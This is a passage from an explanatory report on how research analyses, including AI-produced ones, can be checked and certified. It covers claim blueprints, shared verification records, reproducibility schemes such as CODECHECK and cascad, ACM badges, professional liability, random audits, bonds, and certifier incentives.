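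Ma's prototype is a shared editor in which a person can change a graph in a browser while an AI agent changes it from the command line. Each receives the other's edits within about 200 milliseconds. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints help reviewers. To do so, Ma suggests timing how long authors take to make them, and comparing reviewers' speed and the number of errors they find with a blueprint and with an ordinary paper.

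### Which checks someone has done

A blueprint shows what a reviewer would need to check, but somebody also has to record the result. Researchers test one another's work when they teach a proof, reuse a method or run someone's code, though most of what they learn stays in private notes. Zong and Zhang propose a "Community Verification Layer", a shared system that would work alongside journals and conferences, collecting these checks and directing reviewers to neglected claims.

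Each evaluation would cover one claim in one specific version of a paper, since authors revise their work. OpenAI changed 14 of its mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, so someone who had checked a lemma in the first version might not have checked the second version's lemma. Each evaluation would also record the evaluator's evidence, confidence, conflicts of interest and use of AI, and link to later corrections or retractions.

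Evaluators would give a first judgment before seeing anyone else's. They could revise it afterwards, but the system would keep both versions. Zong and Zhang cite experiments in other areas in which people changed their assessments after seeing other people's, which made opinions less varied but no more accurate. If ten reviewers approve a paper after reading an earlier reviewer's praise, they may be doing little more than repeating it.

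The system would sort contributions by depth, so that many quick endorsements couldn't outweigh one detailed audit.

| Level | What someone does | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Notes the topic and related work | The paper is relevant to a subject |
| 1. Comprehension | Summarises its claims, assumptions and limits | This is what the paper argues |
| 2. Claim check | Checks one citation, figure, assumption or step of a proof | Someone checked this part |
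| 3. Technical audit | Examines much of a proof, method or analysis | Someone audited these parts under stated conditions |
| 4. Execution | Runs the code or inspects the data | The supplied material gives these outputs |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreates the results with much the same data and procedure | Repeating the analysis does or doesn't give the reported results |
| 6. Replication | Tests the finding on independent evidence | The finding does or doesn't hold there |
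| 7. Later use | Successfully applies or extends the result | The result proved useful or valid in that setting |

A higher level isn't always a better check. For the mass-produced finance papers, a level 3 audit might reveal how many signals the researchers tried, but running the code at level 4 would not. Level 7 needs particular care because people can use a result for years without noticing that it is false. Readers would learn more from a list of all the checks on a claim than from the highest level it reached.

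### Following claims and track records

Readers would still have to look these records up, but Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how AI could do it for them. With "provenance tracing", a reader who tapped on a claim in an article or chatbot answer would see the chain of sources behind it. Software would split documents into single claims, follow their citations, infer missing links and estimate how reliable each source was. It would also look for circular citations, such as the one between Wikipedia and the newspapers over the "Brazilian aardvark".

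Bixonimania would have been harder to catch because the chain from the medical journal to the fake preprints wasn't circular, and software that gave journals a high score might have treated the disease as well established. Forethought also expects errors to build up along a chain. If an AI system reads each link correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a chain of five links right only 77% of the time.

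"Reliability tracking" would rate people and organisations. An AI system would sample someone's past public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. This would give Goldman's novice the track records that are hard to collect. Forethought estimates that rating one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and many readers could share that cost.

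People could improve their ratings by saying only obvious things or by deleting predictions that turned out wrong. Forethought proposes tracking deletions and noting who makes interesting claims. It would also publish the scoring method, since people with poor ratings will have a strong motive to attack it. Deciding what counts as true in a controversial field is harder. If users choose which sources to trust, as Forethought suggests, they may get ratings that match what they already believe.

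### Can the records themselves be trusted?

All of these records take work, often from people who gain little from it. Ma thinks earlier formats such as nanopublications stalled for this reason. As an invented example, if a blueprint takes an author ten hours to make and saves each checker three, it saves time overall only once a fourth person checks the paper. The FARS papers that got any reviews received about two each. Ma also acknowledges that journals might demand blueprints without making reviewers' work much easier.

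Ma replies that AI agents can now do much of the structuring. That would reduce the work, but it would also make a convincing record as easy to produce as a convincing paper. An agent could draw a complete-looking graph from a paper with no real argument. Ma grants this and argues only that some faults would be easier to see, such as two claims that support each other in a circle or a source that doesn't support the claim it is linked to. A fabricated clinical trial would still look like any other evidence in the graph.

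People could also game the record of checks by filing many quick evaluations or approving their friends' work. Zong and Zhang say the system would fail if it rewarded volume. They would privately verify every contributor's identity, even if the contributor used a pseudonym in public, and would base credit on the quality and depth of a check. But somebody has to judge that quality, which takes some of the expert time the system is supposed to save. Zong and Zhang also recognise that a worthless paper might gain respectability just by having an entry, so they would let papers in without promising them expert attention.

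Some research may not break down into separate claims. Zong and Zhang would let each field set its own standards of evidence within a common format. Ma limits the proposal to work organised around claims and evidence, and accepts that it may suit interpretive and ethnographic research poorly. For example, a historian's account of a political friendship may depend on how several hundred letters read together. The blueprint for that account might centre on one large synthesis node, and a reviewer would still have to read the letters to check it.

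## Who certifies an analysis, and what a certificate is worth

Most readers won't study a record of every check on an analysis, and would rather have someone they trust study it and vouch for the result. *Certification* is a statement by an accountable party that a claim or analysis has passed a stated check. The certifier decides what counts as passing, and can lose money, a licence or a reputation by vouching for bad work.

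A certifier can vouch for one analysis, for the system that produced it, or for the person who signs it. Suppose an AI system estimates how much money an insurer should set aside for future claims. An outside team could redo the estimate and confirm it. A testing laboratory could certify the AI system because it solved 95% of a set of sample problems. A professional body could certify the actuary who signs the estimate. If the certified system then produces 1,000 estimates, about 50 will be wrong even if the real cases are no harder than the samples, and the certificate doesn't identify which ones. The actuary's licence shows that they passed exams, not that they checked this estimate. A Lean proof is closer to the outside team's certificate, because the kernel has checked that particular proof.

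### What a reader learns from a certificate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier approves 90% of sound analyses and 30% of unsound ones. If *p* is the share of submissions that are sound, the sound share of certified analyses is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)).

The table compares this certifier with a stricter one that approves only 3% of unsound analyses.

| Sound share of submissions | Sound share of certified work, if 30% of unsound work passes | If 3% passes |
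|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 25% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 25% | 77% |
| 2% | 6% | 38% |

A certificate loses value as unsound submissions multiply, even if the certifier's standard stays the same. If a certifier receives 100 sound and 100 unsound analyses a year and approves 90 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones, 75% of the work it certifies is sound. If AI tools then add 800 unsound analyses a year and the certifier approves the same share, it certifies 270 unsound ones, and only 25% of certified work is sound. To get back to 75%, it would have to reject about 97% of unsound analyses, up from 70%.

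This calculation treats certification as a filter. Many certifiers also tell authors what is wrong and let them resubmit, which can improve the work even if nearly everyone eventually passes.

### Certificates that the code works

In CODECHECK, a volunteer scheme described by Nüst and Eglen (2021), an author supplies code, data and instructions, and a volunteer runs the code. If the code fails, the volunteer reports the problem and waits for the author to fix it. The volunteer then writes a certificate describing what they ran, with copies of the output. The check takes two to five hours, not counting computing time.

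The standard is deliberately low. According to Eglen and Nüst (2026), in *CODECHECK*, the code only has to have worked once for someone else, and the volunteer doesn't judge whether the method suits the research question. As of April 2026, Eglen had never failed in a reproduction, and both researchers admit that cheating would be very easy. A certificate is good evidence that the author shared working code, but it does little to separate sound analyses from unsound ones.

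Few authors volunteer even for these checks. Delft University of Technology began offering them to its researchers in autumn 2024 and received few requests, according to 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK in Practice* (2025). The university then partnered with a data archive that invites authors to take part when they deposit software. By June 2025, three publications had passed the checks.

The French nonprofit cascad runs a stricter check. In *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, its co-founder Pérignon describes how a verifier recreates the authors' computing setup, runs all the code, and compares the output with every number in the paper's tables and every curve in its figures. When cascad did this for 168 research teams in a finance project, the code reproduced the teams' results exactly only 52% of the time. Pérignon cites an estimate that 12 leading economics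 journals would pay $763 per paper if each ran its own checks, and $330 if they shared one team.

A shared certifier can also handle confidential data more easily than individual journals can. Researchers had published 134 articles in 91 journals using data from one secure French centre. Each journal would have had to go through a long accreditation process to see the data, but cascad can check papers for all of them.

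The American Economic Association checks papers on a larger scale. According to *Impacts of AEA Data Editing*, by the association's Data Editor, requests to check about 2,791 manuscripts since 2018 have led to 4,470 reports telling authors what to improve. Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all the checking.

Journal transparency rules seem to make published analyses more reproducible. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI-assisted workflow to rerun 384 papers from three leading political science journals. They put the share of papers whose regression estimates could be fully reproduced at 29.6% before the journals adopted new transparency rules and 79.8% afterwards. Data sharing was already becoming more common, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. Among papers with accessible materials, 94.4% were fully reproducible regardless of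 age, so the rules probably helped mostly by getting authors to supply their data and code.

### Badges for different checks

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, gives papers three types of badge, which it lists in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A paper can have any one without the others. "Available" means that the authors put their artifacts, such as code and data, in a public archive. "Evaluated" means that reviewers found the artifacts documented, complete and usable. "Validated" means that another team obtained the main results.

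It is easy to read too much into an "Evaluated" badge. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that reviewers confirm that the code can produce results but don't confirm that it produced the ones in the paper. Authors can also decline the evaluation, and at most conferences it happens after the paper is accepted. At SPLASH, a programming conference, almost all submitted artifacts typically earn at least one badge.

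The evidence that badges improve research is mixed. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% came with artifacts, and 44% of those ran. Setting up evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to either figure. But the "Available" badge is meant to keep artifacts accessible, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites a finding that papers with this badge were more likely to have artifacts that people could still get years later.

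Badges may be worth less for research on commercial AI models, because companies keep changing the models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) selected 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to have complete artifacts. Only five were complete enough to run, and the team couldn't fully reproduce any of them.

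### What a deeper check finds

The Institute for Replication asks researchers to reproduce published papers and then look for weaknesses. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers the institute's first 110 papers, all from journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams reproduced 85% of the results but found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some authors had duplicated many observations or mislabelled who received the treatment.

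Code with a mislabelled variable gives the same wrong answer every time, so it can pass a reproducibility check. American Economic Association data editor Vilhuber and a co-author write that replication packages "may be reproducible, but wrong" (2022).

The teams also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, such as excluding outliers. Of the originally statistically significant estimates, 72% remained significant in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience tended to find less robust results, so less experienced teams probably missed some weaknesses. Before publishing a report, the institute sends it to the original authors for a response. According to Brodeur's supplement, the two sides still disagreed about something in 23% of cases, but never about whether a coding error existed.

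This work took a team 13 active days on average, compared with a few hours for a CODECHECK. By late 2025 more than 3,500 researchers had taken part in the institute's events, many of them to learn and meet people. Volunteers can therefore do more deep checking than the low demand for certificates suggests. But they chose most of the papers themselves from short lists, and a certifier would also have to find people to check papers that nobody would choose.

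### When a named person is liable

Volunteers who miss an error usually face no penalty. Even cascad promises only its best efforts and accepts no liability if a result turns out not to be reproducible. Engineers, auditors and actuaries risk more when they sign off on work.

A licensed engineer who seals a building's design takes responsibility for it, including calculations done by assistants or software. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a changed connection without calculating whether it could carry the load, and Missouri later revoked two engineers' licences. Liability established who had to answer for the design and gave other engineers a strong reason to check such changes, though it didn't prevent the collapse.

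Auditors sign a more limited statement. They test samples of a company's records and give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but they don't guarantee every figure. In the United States, an actuary signs an opinion on whether an insurer's reserves are reasonable, and later claims show how good that judgement was. All three professions sign for work that other people did, so they could sign for an AI system's work in much the same way.

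The penalty for signing a bad analysis has to be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper check would take $4,500 worth of an actuary's time, and that there is a 1% chance that an estimate is badly wrong and someone traces the mistake to the signer. Signing without checking is then cheaper on average unless the signer would lose more than $450,000 when caught. Losing a licence might cost that much. A consulting firm that has to refund a fifth of its fee, as Deloitte did in Australia, loses much less.

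Most research has no client who can sue. In a 2025 position statement, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and three partner organisations said that authors are responsible for their whole review, including any decision to use AI, and should report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Readers therefore know who should answer for a mistake, although the authors usually risk only their reputation.

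### Proposals for AI-made analysis

*Experiments with signed results.* Keita and Homan print two invented tables of plausible results and ask which is real. They propose that conferences require a signed record of each experiment. While the experiment runs, software records the code, settings, results and processor activity. An independent service then signs the record with a key the authors don't have, so any later change to a number invalidates the signature. TRACE, another project, also aims to certify the original run so that nobody has to repeat it.

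Such a record could expose the invented results that reviewers described in some FARS papers. It wouldn't reveal a badly designed experiment, and authors could still hide unfavourable runs by doing them outside the system. Someone who tampered with the operating system could also feed the software false readings. Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a tool for this purpose, so they have an interest in conferences adopting the idea.

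*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes giving each claim a status based on how thoroughly people have checked it, with explicit conditions for changing that status. An AI-written analysis could start as provisional, rise when someone reproduces it, and rise again when it holds up on new data. Its status should also fall when someone finds an error, since otherwise a status earned in 2026 may mislead readers in 2030.

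*Random audits.* These are much cheaper than certifying everything. But the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, *qcL* > *G* (audit rate × catch rate × penalty > gain), ignores the share *f* of sound papers that auditors wrongly fail. Honest authors then face the penalty too, which makes honesty less attractive, and the condition becomes

*q*(*c* − *f*)*L* > *G*.

With *q* at 5%, *c* at 60% and *f* at 10%, the penalty has to be more than 40 times the gain. At that level, an honest author loses 0.2*G* per paper on average. If a paper instead fails only when two auditors independently reject it, the catch rate falls to 36% and the false-rejection rate to 1%. The penalty then has to rise to 57 times the gain, but the honest author's expected loss falls to about 0.03*G*. A right of appeal can therefore make heavy penalties much fairer, provided the second auditor is independent.

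A company that mass-produces papers could close before anyone collects a penalty. A journal could therefore require it to deposit the money in advance as a bond, and return it after a set period. If cheating gained the company $500 per paper and the journal audited 10% of papers, with the original catch and false-rejection rates, the bond would have to exceed $10,000 per paper. For FARS's 166 papers, that would come to $1.66 million, about nine times what they cost to produce.

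The journal could pay the bond to whoever finds a fatal error. If a check costs $1,000 and finds 60% of such errors, a $10,000 reward makes checking profitable on average only when more than about 17% of papers are unsound. Below that share, people would stop checking, and cheating would become safer again. Rewards can therefore supplement random audits but not replace them.

An insurer that had to pay for the harm from bad analyses would have a reason to check them, and could charge careless producers more. This could work for engineering or financial advice, where clients can show what they lost, but a false result in a paper rarely leads to an insurance claim. Losses are also harder to insure when many clients could be harmed by the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 clients each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000. If their losses are independent, the insurer will probably pay about 100 claims,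 or $10 million. If they all rely on one model and would all lose money from the same flaw, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

### Whether the law requires outside checks

Lawmakers have mostly considered certifying AI systems. Voss (2026) reports in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* that a proposed New York City law would ban deploying AI models without independent certification of their performance, safety, privacy and effects on different groups. The city already requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. The EU's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems, but providers can assess their own systems for most of the uses it lists.

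None of these measures would require an outsider to check a particular analysis. A certified model could still invent a court case in a brief or misread a clinical trial in a medical report. Some rules apply to individual documents, but they rely on the person responsible for the document to check it. In US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its claims, and the EU's exemption from labelling AI-written text lets publishers do the review themselves.

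This division is practical because there are far fewer AI systems than analyses. Certifying a system also makes sense when it answers the same kind of question many times, as a hiring tool does. Certification is much less informative for a general-purpose model, which may write both legal briefs and safety assessments.

### Who pays the certifier

A certifier who depends on producers for income has a reason to approve their work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Part of the problem was the agencies' models, which underestimated how likely house prices were to fall nationwide. An independent certifier using the same models could have made many of the same mistakes.

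Research certifiers face a milder version of this conflict. Research Square, which hosts preprints, has advertised a $100 assessment of how well a paper reports its methods. Its staff list the necessary changes, and authors who make them get a badge. This may improve papers, but a company that sells badges loses customers if the badges are too hard to get.

Producers can pay for checks without choosing who does them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Others were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. A journal could do the same by charging authors a fee and assigning the certifier itself. The arrangement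 between cascad and journals is fairly close to this, because a data editor, not cascad, decides whether a paper passes.

### Whether there are enough certifiers

Certifiers need experts too, so certification could move the shortage of reviewers elsewhere. This is less of a problem for narrow checks. The American Economic Association relies on undergraduates for these, and AI can do more and more of the routine work. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), an AI agent helped reproduce computing experiments for about $34 in model fees, and the researchers estimated that it cut their effort by a factor of four to six. They thought better-organised code and data would have helped more than a more capable model.

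Finding serious errors has proved harder to automate. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams using ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead 37%. Xu and Yang's success rate suggests that newer systems have largely closed the gap in running code. But the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams, a skill that rerunning code doesn't test.

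Certification can save expert time even if it needs the same experts. In the earlier example of ten 20-hour checks, one certifier's check could make the other nine unnecessary if readers trust the certificate enough not to repeat the work. For an analysis that nobody else would have checked, certification uses 20 hours and saves none, so it makes most sense for work that many people will rely on.

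### Newcomers, and readers who trust the badge

Fees and bonds are hardest on researchers with little money. A $763 check is a small addition to a large grant but could stop an unfunded student from applying. Some schemes don't charge. ZBW's *Codecheck* describes CODECHECK's "Buddy Exchange", in which researchers check someone else's code and get their own checked in return. Pérignon suggests that journals and research funders share the cost of compulsory checks, since everyone benefits from reliable research. A certificate may even help unknown authors, because without one, readers tend to judge a paper by its authors' names.

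Readers may also stop judging a paper for themselves once they see a badge, much as doctors sometimes defer to a machine's wrong suggestion. Nüst and Eglen acknowledge that a badge reduces a detailed check to a yes or no and may confuse readers about what it covered. They use one anyway because recognition encourages authors to take part. Wording can reduce the confusion. For example, the Delft scheme's badge reads "Code Works", which is hard to mistake for a claim that the conclusions are right. A badge could also list what nobody has checked. On an economics paper, it might read "numbers reproduced, choice of method not reviewed", so readers would know where to start their own checks.
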